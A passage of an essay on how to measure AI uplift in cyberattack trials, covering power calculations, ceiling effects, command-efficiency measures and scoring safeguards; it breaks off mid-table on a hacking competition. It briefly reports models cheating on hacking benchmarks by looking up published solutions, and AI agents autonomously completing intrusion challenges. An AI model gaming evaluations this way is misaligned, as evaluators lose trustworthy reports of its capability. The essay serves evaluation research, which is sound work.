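Here x is 1 with AI and 0 without it, e^β is the hazard ratio, and uᵢ is person i's own multiplier. Someone with a multiplier of 2 finishes at twice the typical rate in both conditions, so including uᵢ keeps that person's speed from being counted as an effect of AI. Attempts that reached the time limit were treated as censored.

A crossover can still understate uplift in hacking trials, because people who learn a technique from AI in the first hour can use it unaided in the second, which improves their unaided results. If AI helps mainly by teaching people, giving each person only one condition is safer.

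### What 71 completed phases could detect

Wan and colleagues used stage clocks, so each completed phase started another clock. If no novice skipped a phase, the 31 novices started 31 + 32 = 63 phases without AI and completed 32 of them (51%). With AI, they started 31 + 39 = 70 phases and completed 39 (56%).

That gap understates any help with the early phases. If AI gets more people past the easy scan, more of them attempt the harder phases, and their failures there count against the AI in the pooled survival curve. Researchers can correct for this by comparing each phase separately. Wan and colleagues plotted those separate curves, and the novices' curves for identifying a vulnerability with and without AI looked well apart, though the difference was not significant. Even then, the novices who started the second phase with AI were not all the same people who had started it without.

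A simpler calculation avoids the pooled curves. No novice finished, so each spent the full hour working through the phases, for a total of 31 hours in each condition. The ratio of the phase completion rates is therefore 39/32, or 1.22. If completions were independent and came at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.9. The trial is thus consistent with AI slowing novices down by a fifth or nearly doubling their speed.

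Rearranging the formula for the number of events gives the smallest hazard ratio that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting:

HR = e^√(4 × 7.85 / 71) = e^0.665 = about 1.9

Wan and colleagues would have needed about 800 completed phases to detect a ratio of 1.22 with the same power. That would have required about 350 novices at the rate these novices completed phases.

Even the figure of 1.9 assumes that the 71 completions were independent, which they were not, because they came from only 31 people. If correlation between the phases each person completed halved the information they carried, the figure would rise to about 2.6. Pairing each novice's two hours would offset some of that increase, because a person's general skill affects both hours and cancels out of the difference, but an ordinary log-rank test does not pair them.

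Wan and colleagues describe the uplift as negligible in their main text, but in their appendix they conclude that they cannot tell whether the observed difference came from Llama 3, chance or bias. The conclusion in the appendix is right, because a trial that would usually fail to detect a 50% increase in novices' speed cannot show that the effect was negligible.

Participants were more favourable to AI in the survey at the end of each session. Of the 31 novices, 22 thought they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, as did 17 of the 31 experts. But the correlation between how much time people saved and how much they thought the model had helped them reach their goals was only 0.04, so asking people how much AI helped evidently could not replace timing them.

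### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

The RAND trial avoided order effects by assigning each participant to only one condition. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned it to find out how much AI helps less skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave AI to about half of the 157 participants and had the rest work without it. They also divided participants into two skill tiers, novices and technical participants, some of whom had a little cybersecurity background.

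Participants attempted three *attack chains*, each covering an attack from beginning to end. The tasks included exploiting operating systems, moving through networks, and finding and using software vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours, compared with one hour per machine in Meta's trial. Those in the AI arm could get advice from chatbots but had to carry out the attacks themselves.

The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results therefore reflect a mixture of models rather than the best one. If the AI users had been spread evenly over these five models, each would have had about 16 users, too few to tell a strong model from a weak one.

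Aguirre and colleagues report in their summary that uplift for novices was strongest on the "first questions" in the chains. They do not say there whether participants could read the questions as they worked, or whether RAND took its times from submitted answers, command logs or participants' own reports. If everyone saw the questions, they served as hints, and the results are weaker evidence of how people would manage a real intrusion.

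The main results were:

| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of AI users who completed a challenge, relative to controls who did | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. The estimates of uplift in completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the gains in speed. The speed comparison is also biased because it includes only people who finished, and so few finished the harder chains that it is probably weak evidence about difficult attacks.

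A gain of 18 points is large, but the trial of 157 people couldn't confirm it. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them. If 20% of those novices completed the easiest chain without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points, which includes zero. RAND would have needed about 96 novices in each arm for 80% power.

The evidence for a difference between the tiers is weaker still. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain among novices may reflect *skill levelling*, in which AI helps the least skilled people most. Suppose completion among technical participants rose from 50% to 55%, again with 39 people in each arm. The novices' gain would then be 13 points larger, with a confidence interval from about −17 to 43 points. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 415 people in each of the four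 groups, or 1,660 in all.

Skill levelling can also appear when AI helps both tiers equally. If 91% of technical participants would have completed the easiest chain without AI, their completion rate could rise by at most 9 points. A rise from 91% to 96% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.4, nearly the same as a rise from 20% to 38%. Readers would need the completion rates in all four groups, not just the differences, to tell whether novices gained more from AI or only had more room to improve.

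### Onboarding and execution uplift

Aguirre and colleagues interpret the gains on the first questions as *onboarding uplift*, in which AI gets people started by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. They contrast this with *execution uplift*, in which AI improves performance on every task in the chain.

If AI mainly helps beginners get started, it could increase the number of people who attempt attacks without making each attempt much more capable. RAND therefore recommends that AI companies avoid enabling new attackers and that businesses prepare for more persistent attackers.

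However, both accounts predict larger gains at the start of a chain. Suppose 1,000 people in each arm attempt a chain of four questions. Without AI, 50% answer the first question, and 40% of those who answer one question also answer the next. Under pure onboarding, AI raises the first rate to 70% and leaves the second at 40%. Under pure execution uplift, AI raises both rates by a fifth, to 60% and 48%.

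| People who answer | Without AI | With AI, onboarding only | With AI, execution uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 500 | 700 | 600 |
| Question 2 | 200 | 280 | 288 |
| Question 3 | 80 | 112 | 138 |
| Question 4 | 32 | 45 | 66 |

Onboarding adds 200 people at the first question and 13 at the last, while execution uplift adds 100 and 34. Both gains are largest at the first question because fewer people remain to benefit later. RAND reports its completion results in percentage points. If it measured gains on the questions the same way, its finding that uplift was strongest early is not evidence for onboarding over execution uplift.

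The two accounts are easier to tell apart using ratios. With onboarding alone, AI users are 1.4 times as likely as controls to answer each question in the chain. With execution uplift, the ratio grows from 1.2 at the first question to about 2.1 at the last. But the ratio at the last question depends on the very few people who answer it, and a trial of RAND's size might have only one or two of them in the control arm.

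Researchers could instead compare the arms only among people who answered the first question, to see whether those with AI were more likely to answer the second. In the example, distinguishing 40% from 48% would take about 600 such people per arm, and so over 1,000 participants per arm. The comparison is also biased towards finding that AI mainly helps with onboarding, because AI may help weaker people answer the first question, and they will tend to fail the second.

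Refusals could also explain the onboarding pattern. In separate tests, Wan and colleagues found that Llama 3 and similar models refused requests about privilege escalation more often than requests about network reconnaissance. Half of RAND's AI users had at least one request refused. If most of these refusals came late in the chains, safeguards would have produced the pattern even if the models could have helped at every stage. An attacker using a model without safeguards would then get more execution uplift than the trial measured.

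Meta's trial provides little support for the simplest version of the onboarding hypothesis. The model had no moderation, and the gap that stood out among novices was in identifying a vulnerability, not in the initial scan. However, that gap could easily be due to chance, and participants already familiar with Linux may have needed little help to run a scan.

Onboarding also combines motivation and skill, which researchers could measure separately. Motivation should keep people working for longer, so a platform could record when each person stopped trying. Skill should help people who would have kept working anyway.

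Two extra arms would test the rest of the account. In one, participants would lose the AI after the first question. If AI helps only with onboarding, they should get as far as participants who keep it. In the other, all participants would be given a foothold at the start, and a random half would also get AI. Everyone would then reach the later tasks regardless of skill, so any difference between the halves would be execution uplift. Until someone runs a trial like this, onboarding is a reasonable hypothesis about the 2025 chatbots, but little evidence favors it over the alternative.

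### The same challenges, given to agents

RAND soon had models that could carry out the challenges. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model run commands by itself, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total to use. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened mainly to get around hung processes.

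The retest reflects what AI could do in April 2026. Agents had therefore already made the human trial's main finding out of date when RAND published the trial on 28 May.

The retest used newer models than the trial and let them run the commands themselves, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Novices using the newer models in a chat window might still have struggled to copy commands correctly and interpret the errors. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the new models as chatbots too, or the old ones as agents.

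RAND's researchers operated the agent in the retest and no novices took part, so it was not an uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a fair inference given how little the researchers contributed, but the retest did not measure what share of novices would manage to install it, notice a hung process or get past a refusal.

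Evidence from a real attacker supports the inference. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. In those sessions, an attacker with little apparent skill gave the agent instructions as vague as "recon this". Because this is a single successful case, we can't tell from it how many other attackers try and fail.

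Using agents also makes it easier to credit an attacker with progress it did not make. During the retest, one model used what another model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. In a timed trial, this would make the second run look faster than it should, and that run might start with a milestone already met. Meta's researchers prevented this by shutting down the target machines and wiping participants' home folders between sessions. Any trial with agents needs the same precaution between runs.

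Researchers also need to check how flags were obtained. Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks in *Every Model Cheats* and found that 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Excluding those successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Researchers who missed such cheating in a trial would credit AI users with intrusions that neither the users nor the model had carried out.

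### What a ceiling does to the measures

A *ceiling effect* is the loss of information when nearly everyone scores at the top of a measure. If RAND repeated its trial with agents, the AI arm might well score at the top while the control arm still scored near the bottom.

That would make it easy to test whether AI makes a difference. Suppose four people attempted a hard chain with an agent and all succeeded, while four attempted it without AI and all failed. If AI made no difference, the chance that all four successes would fall in the same arm is 2 in 70, or about 3%. Eight participants would be enough for a statistically significant result from flags alone, so researchers would not need partial scores.

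Partial scores may also fail to show developers whether a new model gives more uplift than the last one, or whether safeguards reduce uplift. In trials that test these questions, both arms have AI, so both may reach the maximum score.

Take a new model that raises the flag rate from 90% to 95%. This multiplies the odds of success by 2.11, the same as a rise from 5% to 10%. Suppose that with the old model 99% of people find the services, 97% identify the weakness and 95% get a foothold, and that the new model improves the odds of each by the same factor. Whitehead's formula gives these sample sizes per arm:

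| Flag rates in the two arms | Flags only | Ordered scale of milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 406 | 90 |
| 90% and 95% | 406 | 405 |

When almost everyone reaches the flag, the ordered scale reduces the required sample by only one person per arm, because the milestones before the flag only distinguish between people who fail. To distinguish between people who succeed, researchers need milestones beyond the flag, such as reaching a second network or keeping access after a defender resets the passwords.

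Time remains a useful outcome when success rates are near the ceiling, because it can distinguish arms that succeed equally often. For example, the two OpenAI models that solved the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range in every completed run would get the same yes-or-no score. Help Net Security reports, however, that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

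When an agent does the work instead of a person, time to a milestone depends heavily on how fast the company's servers run the model and how many agents the user can afford to run at once. The milestones also come closer together. If a script takes administrator control a few seconds after gaining a foothold, people cannot time the phases themselves, as Meta's participants did, and clock errors that were harmless in a four-hour session can reverse the recorded order of events.

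Some time measures also reach a ceiling. The AI Security Institute tracks models by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, such as 80%. Length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Evaluators look for the task length at which success drops below the chosen reliability, so the set has to include tasks long enough for the model to fail.

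Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the institute's longest tasks, even though each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the token limit the institute could not calculate a horizon. This is another case of censoring, caused here by the limited length of the test tasks. The evaluators know that the horizon is longer than their longest task, but not how much longer.

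Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, but building them is slow compared with the pace of model progress. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. A human trial takes even longer, because researchers also have to recruit people, run the sessions and read the logs.

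Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders who can detect an attack and respond to it. Researchers could then measure outcomes that matter on any network, such as whether an attacker gets administrator control before the defenders shut them out. Adding defenders would also make trials more expensive, and results would be harder to compare because they would depend on the defenders' skill. If a skilled defender covered more of the AI arm's sessions, that could hide real uplift, so researchers would have to assign defenders to sessions at random.

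Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that saturated benchmarks can still confirm that a model has reached a given level, compare smaller models and measure specific skills. In uplift trials, researchers could use challenges at the ceiling to test whether safeguards stop novices from getting help that the same model would otherwise give. If nearly everyone captures the flag with the unrestricted model, a trial has plenty of room to detect a drop in the success rate when safeguards work.

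Researchers can easily check whether the AI can solve the tasks alone by testing it just before they recruit participants. If an agent solves every task from a one-line prompt, the stages where novices differ probably come before the first scan. The useful milestones would then be installing the agent, getting it to accept the task, and noticing when it has stopped working.

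## Command efficiency and the risk of rewarding activity

Every participant who opens a terminal leaves a command log, including the many who reach no milestone on a hard task. Researchers can use these logs to measure how efficiently people worked, which is appealing when they can learn almost nothing about most participants from flags and times. But such a measure may capture how busy people were instead of how far they got. For example, Dana ran 210 commands in four hours and never learned that the vulnerable program existed.

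### Four measures and one session

There are four main candidates. In the formulas, C is the number of commands a participant ran and M is the number of milestones they reached.

commands per milestone = C / M

length ratio = (commands the reference solution needs to reach the participant's furthest milestone) / C

wasted share = (commands that failed or repeated an earlier one) / C

idle share = (total time in gaps longer than a set limit) / (length of the session)

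An efficient session has few commands per milestone, a length ratio near 1, and low wasted and idle shares.

Another invented participant, Ines, attempts the same task as Dana and Omar. These are all the commands Ines runs up to the foothold:

| Minute | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scan the common ports | Lists only the website |
| 2 | Same scan again | Same list |
| 3 | Scan every port, with a mistyped address | No reply |
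| 4 | Scan every port | Lists the file-sharing program at minute 14 (service found) |
| 15 | Ask the program for its version | Returns the version number |
| 16 | Search for attack code | Finds the published flaw (weakness identified) |
| 20 | Run the attack code | Fails because the return address is wrong |
| 21 | Same attack again | Fails again |
| 46 | Run the attack with a new return address | Opens a session on the target |
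| 47 | Show the current account | Returns an ordinary account (foothold) |

Ines ran ten commands and reached three milestones, or 3.3 commands per milestone. The reference solution needs five commands, so the length ratio is 0.5. Four of her commands failed or repeated an earlier one, so the wasted share is 40%. If gaps of more than five minutes between commands count as idle, she had two idle gaps, of 11 and 25 minutes. They total 36 of the 47 minutes, an idle share of 77%.

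Idle share greatly understates Ines's effort. A scan was running for ten of the 11 minutes, and Ines spent the 25 minutes reading about how to calculate the return address, which was probably the most productive part of the session.

The measures would disagree more sharply if Ines's session had gone a little differently. In the second row of the table below, Ines reruns the failing attack every minute instead of reading. In the third, Ines scans every port and then gives up. In the fourth, Ines pastes in one chatbot script that does everything in 12 minutes.

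| Session | Milestones | Commands per milestone | Length ratio | Wasted share | Idle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines as recorded | 3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 40% | 77% |
| Reruns the attack instead of reading | 2 | 16.5 | 0.09 | 88% | 23% |
| Gives up after one scan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Pastes one script | 3 | 0.33 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

Efficiency measures divide by effort, so they can reward people for stopping early. For example, someone who gives up after one scan gets a perfect length ratio. Idle share has a different problem, because someone who keeps rerunning a broken attack gets the best idle share in the table. Researchers therefore have to report these measures alongside the number of milestones, never in place of it.

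Commands per milestone is also undefined for participants who reach no milestones, such as Dana, whose 210 commands would be divided by zero. Dropping these participants would cause the same bias as timing only those who finish. Milestones per command avoids this because Dana then scores zero.

The idle share also depends on an arbitrary time limit. Raising the limit from 5 minutes to 20 would cut Ines's idle share to 53%, and raising it to 30 would cut it to zero. *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* points out that a gap in the log could mean that a student has given up or is talking to the teacher. Recording more kinds of activity makes gaps easier to interpret. In the hacking contests described in *SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025), the researchers logged browser clicks, clipboard contents and the programs each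 participant started, so they could tell whether a participant was reading or away.

### The same count can mean skill or struggle

In *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering*, Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues (2022) analysed 8,834 commands from 113 trainees in 18 sessions. They first used *pattern mining*, in which software searches the logs for if-then rules that often hold. Each rule has a confidence, which is how often the "then" part holds when the "if" part does, and a support, which is the share of all commands that fit the whole rule.

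In one of the two trainings, 64% of commands in Metasploit, a popular attack program, were followed by only a short gap before the next command. These made up 23% of all commands, so Metasploit accounted for about 0.23/0.64 = 36% of all commands, although only one task needed it. Švábenský and colleagues suggest that the gaps were short either because the commands were simple or because the trainees were guessing.

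They also used *clustering* to group trainees with similar logs. For each trainee, the software counted Linux commands, Metasploit commands, changes of option on the same tool and requests for help, and measured the average gap between commands. Six of the 72 trainees formed a group with the most Metasploit commands and the shortest gaps, which suggests trial and error. A second group, of 14 trainees, had the fewest Linux commands and the longest gaps, and probably didn't get far. Both very high and very low activity could therefore be signs of trouble.

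These are interpretations of the commands, and Švábenský and colleagues did not test them against a separate record of who succeeded. The groups changed almost completely when they clustered trainees by tools used instead of by these five features.

The share of commands that were wasted can be misleading. One trainee ran a password-cracking program 24 times in about five minutes without success, stopped for four minutes, and then entered a correct command. Failures made up 96% of the attempts, but the trainee probably found the answer during the pause, when the log recorded no commands.

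Activity can still predict success when a model combines many features. *Detecting Unsuccessful Students* used logs from 313 students on two platforms to predict who would complete at least half of an exercise. The features included commands per task, commands per minute, repeats and time gaps. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 88% on one platform and 82% on the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of struggling and successful students that the model classifies correctly.

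The 88% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used one of the features, how often a student displayed the official solutions, to decide who had succeeded. The 82% doesn't have this problem, but it comes from only 69 students, 14 of whom were unsuccessful. The paper also describes a study of 11 professionals by Silva and colleagues, in which shorter gaps between submitted answers were associated with more wrong answers, the opposite of the assumption behind an idle-time penalty.

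A model like this is useful to a teacher but would be risky in an uplift trial. Its data came from students working between 2020 and 2022, without today's AI. If AI changes how many commands people run at a given level of success, the model's predictions will be wrong in the AI arm, and the error will look like an effect of AI.

### Effort aimed at the wrong machines

The best evidence on professionals comes from the Tularosa Study, which did not involve AI. In it, 139 red teamers, people paid to attack networks to test them, each spent a day on a simulated network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 123 of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, with or without decoys on the network, and with or without a warning that there might be deception. Each network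 had 50 real machines, and those with decoys also had 50 fake machines that answered scans but could not be broken into.

Participants without decoys typed 10,564 keystrokes on average, and those with decoys typed 8,734. The groups without decoys also made more progress, so activity was associated with success, but only weakly. The difference in keystrokes was small, at 21%, and only just significant (p = 0.047) after the researchers removed 16 people whose low counts they attributed to recording errors. Participants in the group with neither decoys nor a warning reported an average of 8.4 successful attacks, while the two groups with decoys reported 2.3 and 1.9. Using keystrokes to measure progress would therefore have greatly underestimated the effect of the decoys.

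The targets of participants' commands were more informative. In the groups with decoys, 52% of the commands that contained a machine's address named a decoy. A reader of the log can't distinguish those commands from useful ones without knowing which machines are fake.

Among people who faced decoys, a warning led to more activity and apparently less progress. Warned participants set off an average of 19,668 decoy alerts, compared with 12,090 for unwarned participants, and the increase came from scanning and other light contact. Eleven of the 30 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned participants. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned group made less progress, but the evidence is indirect because logging in to a decoy gains an attacker nothing.

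The study also shows that early activity reveals little. EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, worked against several of the real machines. Participants with and without decoys mentioned it about equally often in what they typed, but those without decoys loaded the attack code an average of 17.3 times, compared with 4.6 times for those with decoys.

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, used a measure that takes direction into account:

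on-path share = (commands aimed at machines on a working attack route) / (all commands aimed at machines)

Beltz and colleagues compared 61 skilled attackers on a network with and without psychological traps, such as a worthless file named like a password list. Attackers who faced the traps had a lower on-path share (p = 0.003) and also got less deep into the network (p = 0.0495), so the efficiency measure fell along with real progress. However, the groups ran in different months, so they may have differed in something other than the traps.

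Even a script that picked machines at random would have an on-path share of about 34%, because the working route covered 13 of the 38 machines. Researchers also have to know the routes in advance to calculate the share, so they can't use it for a range like Zero Energy.

### Counting attack techniques

Researchers can also count techniques instead of commands. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) counted them for 33 of the professionals from the GAMBiT experiments. An AI model sorted the network's security alerts into 11 categories, such as reconnaissance and lateral movement (moving from one machine to another). The researchers then tested whether four psychological scales predicted how often each person used each technique.

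They counted 1,964 uses of techniques, and 1,399 of these (71%) were reconnaissance. Initial access, the category closest to a foothold, appeared 53 times. If each use earned one point, the average participant would have scored about 60 points, 42 of them for reconnaissance.

Expertise did not predict the counts (p = 0.58). This is a reason to doubt that they measure skill, although all 33 participants had already passed a skills test. Participants who scored higher on reflective thinking did less reconnaissance and more lateral movement. Kim and colleagues suggest that these participants worked more strategically, but their model doesn't include a measure of success, so it can't show whether that approach worked better.

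Even the link with reflective thinking is uncertain. The counts varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumed, so the model underestimates the uncertainty. This makes the tests less cautious, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes them more so. A common correction divides each test statistic by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. This lowers the largest statistic among the 12 individual effects they report from 3.59 to 1.88, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, so none of those effects would remain significant.

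Alerts are also a biased record of what people did, because scans set off many of them, while a careful attacker who logs in with a stolen password may set off none.

### More output without more understanding

None of those studies compared people with and without AI. *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented by Basque, Doria and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2026, made that comparison for reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each of the 48 participants, half of them novices and half experts, analysed two programs and had AI help on one, chosen at random. The models were from the GPT-4o generation.

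The platform logged clicks, movements between parts of the program, and every name or comment a participant added to the code. Participants then explained in writing how to get the flag, and two reviewers scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

On both programs, novices clicked more than experts but scored lower on understanding. On one of them, novices clicked an average of 636 times and scored 3.8, while experts clicked 512 times and scored 5.4.

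AI increased the number of names and comments from 54 to 84 per program for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. People who wrote more of them by hand understood the program better (p = 0.01), but the number written by AI showed no such relationship (p = 0.34). Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name forces a person to decide what the code does, and an AI-written name lets them skip that step. People who already understood the code may also have found it easier to name things. Under either explanation, the count stops indicating understanding once AI writes the names and comments.

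The number of questions participants asked the AI was no better a guide to their understanding. The ten with the highest rates of understanding asked 29 questions on average and the bottom ten asked 37, but the difference was not significant. The bottom ten did ask twice as many questions about each part of the program.

AI also created unproductive work. Three participants reported a nonexistent memory flaw that the AI had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on that code. In a summary, EURECOM, one of the institutes involved, reports false leads from the AI in about 20% of sessions. The paper doesn't support that figure. It reports misunderstandings in 20 of 96 explanations, and half of those 20 came from people working without AI.

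The study's main result is itself an efficiency measure. Novices gained 0.07 points of understanding per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, which the paper reports as a 98% improvement based on unrounded figures. Someone who scores 2 points in 20 minutes has the same rate as someone who scores 8 in 80, but only the second person has worked out how to get the flag. A higher rate may therefore mean that novices understood more or that they stopped sooner.

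### What a command count means when AI writes the commands

Suppose Ines pastes in a script of 50 commands, only five of which were needed, and waits while it reaches all three milestones. A logger that records what people type at the prompt counts one command, or 0.33 per milestone. A logger that records every program the computer starts counts 50, or 16.7 per milestone. Depending on the logger, Ines looks either ten times as efficient as in the original session or one-fifth as efficient, and neither figure describes what she did.

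An agent widens the gap because it can run hundreds of commands that its user never reads. *Cochise* (2026) describes software for testing AI hacking agents. The software logs every command the agent issues under its own label, together with the output. A trial could at least do the same and report separately what the person typed or pasted and what the agent ran.

There may be little to report in the first category for many users. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) used an AI model to label 48 conversations between contestants and AI systems in a hacking contest. The model classed only one contestant as working independently. Human reviewers agreed with its labels in 12 of the 15 conversations they checked, so the exact number is uncertain.

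Chatbots cause a different distortion. When asked what to try next, a chatbot will usually suggest several reasonable scans, and Tang and colleagues found that people seldom reject a chatbot's suggestions. Four useless scans from a chatbot would look better in a log than four useless scans by a beginner, because the chatbot's scans contain no typing errors and don't repeat each other, so their wasted share would be recorded as zero.

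Counting commands made some sense when each one took a person time and thought. AI can issue them with almost no human effort, so it is better to divide progress by something the attacker still has to limit, such as minutes of human attention, money spent on the model, or alerts that a defender might notice. Alerts are particularly useful because counting them penalises pointless scanning, whether the person or the AI chose to do it, but they mean little on a range that nobody is monitoring.

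### How scores reward superficial activity

Easy early milestones are the most common problem, because AI can raise scores through them without producing more break-ins. Giving credit for running a tool that reveals nothing is worse, because a chatbot can suggest many tools to run.

Written answers can also earn credit without much understanding. In the scoring scheme Basque and colleagues used, a participant could earn three of the eight points on one program, and two on the other, by naming the standard algorithms it contained. AI correctly named functions that implement standard algorithms 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Some of the novices' gain may therefore have come from copying the AI's labels.

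Paying participants for each milestone can encourage them to exploit these weaknesses. Suppose a trial has five tasks with five milestones each and pays $10 per milestone. A participant who reaches the two easiest milestones on every task earns $100, while one who spends the same time completing a single task earns $50. Because AI makes the easy milestones quicker to reach, participants in the AI arm have a stronger incentive to move on to the next task early. The trial could then conclude that AI makes people pursue attacks less deeply, when the payment scheme caused the difference. Basque and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone who finished both sessions a $50 gift card, whether or not their answers were right. However, a flat fee gives people less reason to persist with a hard task, so a bonus paid only for the flag may be a better compromise.

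### The case for counting exploration

Scanning has some value, because an attacker who doesn't know the network has to explore it. Most of what they try will fail. All but one of the professionals in the study by Kim and colleagues did some reconnaissance. In the study by Basque and colleagues, experts returned to each part of a program 9.5 times on average, almost as often as novices, who returned 9.9 times. A score that penalised these returns would penalise both groups about equally.

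Failure is normal for skilled people too. In the Tularosa group that reported the most successful attacks, participants' screens showed 1,121 failure messages and 235 success messages from EternalBlue, so 83% were failures.

Ruling out an approach is also a kind of progress. If Dana had established in the first half hour that the website was a dead end, Dana might have made better use of the remaining three and a half hours. A score based only on the planned route gives no credit for ruling out other approaches, and it favours participants whose AI happens to suggest the textbook attack.

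These are good reasons not to deduct points for exploration, but weaker reasons to award them, because an uplift trial measures what people achieved, and two people can explore equally hard with very different results. Researchers can report exploration separately, for example as the number of different machines and services each person examined. This lets readers see whether AI led people to search more widely, without mistaking a wider search for a break-in.

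### Testing the safeguards

One safeguard is to give credit only for a change of state, such as a new foothold, or for information the participant later used. Finding the file-sharing program would count only after the participant sent a command to it. The table shows how many of the first three milestones each of four sessions would earn under this rule and two looser ones. The useless script runs a scanner, a search and an attack program, all with the wrong settings.

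| Session | Credit for running the tool | Credit for getting the result | Credit for using the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless script | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic scan of every port, then nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ines | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Person who finds the service in the last minute | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The strictest rule gives no credit for the automatic scan, but it also gives none to people who ran out of time to use a discovery. That can bias a trial, because AI users often act on a result within seconds while unaided people stop to think. If ten people in each arm found the service just before the deadline, all ten AI users might use it in time, but only four of the unaided people. Researchers can reduce this bias by ignoring everyone's discoveries in the last 15 minutes. They also need to check that the information used was relevant, since participants in the Tularosa Study made plenty of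 use of what they had learned about decoys.

Hiding the scoring rules makes it harder for participants to collect easy points on purpose. The Tularosa Study went further and used no flags, on the view that explicit targets would change how professionals behaved. It therefore had no simple measure of success and had to construct one from keystrokes, screen recordings and participants' own reports. Hiding the rules also does not stop a chatbot from suggesting useless scans to a participant who is trying sincerely. If payment depends on the score, participants are entitled to know roughly how to earn it. A reasonable compromise is to tell them the goal and the basis of payment, but not the milestones. A pilot that shows the milestones to a random half of each arm would test whether hiding them makes a difference.

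Reviewers who don't know which arm a log came from can't favour one, but long, tidy scripts with a comment on every line may reveal that AI wrote them. Researchers can check for this by asking reviewers to guess the arm after they score each log. With 25 logs from each arm, a reviewer guessing at random would get about 25 of the 50 right, and would get 33 or more right less than 2% of the time. If reviewers get 33 or more right, they should instead score from records on the target, which show what happened there but not who wrote the command.

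Hiding the study arm from reviewers cannot fix a bad scoring rule. The two reviewers in the reverse-engineering study agreed on 753 of 768 points, or 98%, but the scheme they applied rewarded people for naming algorithms. High agreement shows that reviewers applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may still reward the wrong thing.

The most direct check is to score a session that makes no progress. Researchers write a script that runs 240 different commands against the target, one a minute for four hours. The commands are typed correctly, but none can reveal anything useful. By the measures at the start of this section, the session would look busy, with wasted and idle shares of 0%. Its progress score should be zero. If it isn't, some scoring rule gives credit for activity.

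This works only if the noise is useless. A script that scans every port will find the file-sharing program, and a rule that gives it a point for doing so is working correctly. That result is still useful because it shows that participants can reach the milestone without judgement, and researchers may decide to give that milestone little weight. It therefore makes sense to run two scripts, one whose commands can't reveal anything about the target and one that blindly runs a standard vulnerability scanner.

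If the script chooses its commands at random, one run is not enough. Even if 20 runs all score zero, the true rate of false credit could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Researchers should also score a run of the reference solution, because a broken scoring program that gives every run zero would pass the noise test.

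## What competition records show about speed with AI

Public hacking competitions attract thousands of teams, many of which now use AI, and the platforms record when each team submits each flag. These records cover far more people than any uplift trial, and those people often work for days on problems they want to solve. But the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, and a submission time shows when a team finished a challenge but doesn't show how long the team worked on it.

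### NeuroGrid

The largest direct comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition that Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Human-only teams and teams that supervised AI agents competed on the same 36 challenges in separate versions of the event. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

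Hack The Box sells cybersecurity training and uses the results to urge employers to train their staff in AI, so it has a commercial interest in the findings. It published solve rates and times but no command logs or AI transcripts.

For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged these ratios. It also compared the teams' median solve times.

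| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI relative to human-only | Speed, AI relative to human-only |
|---|---|---|
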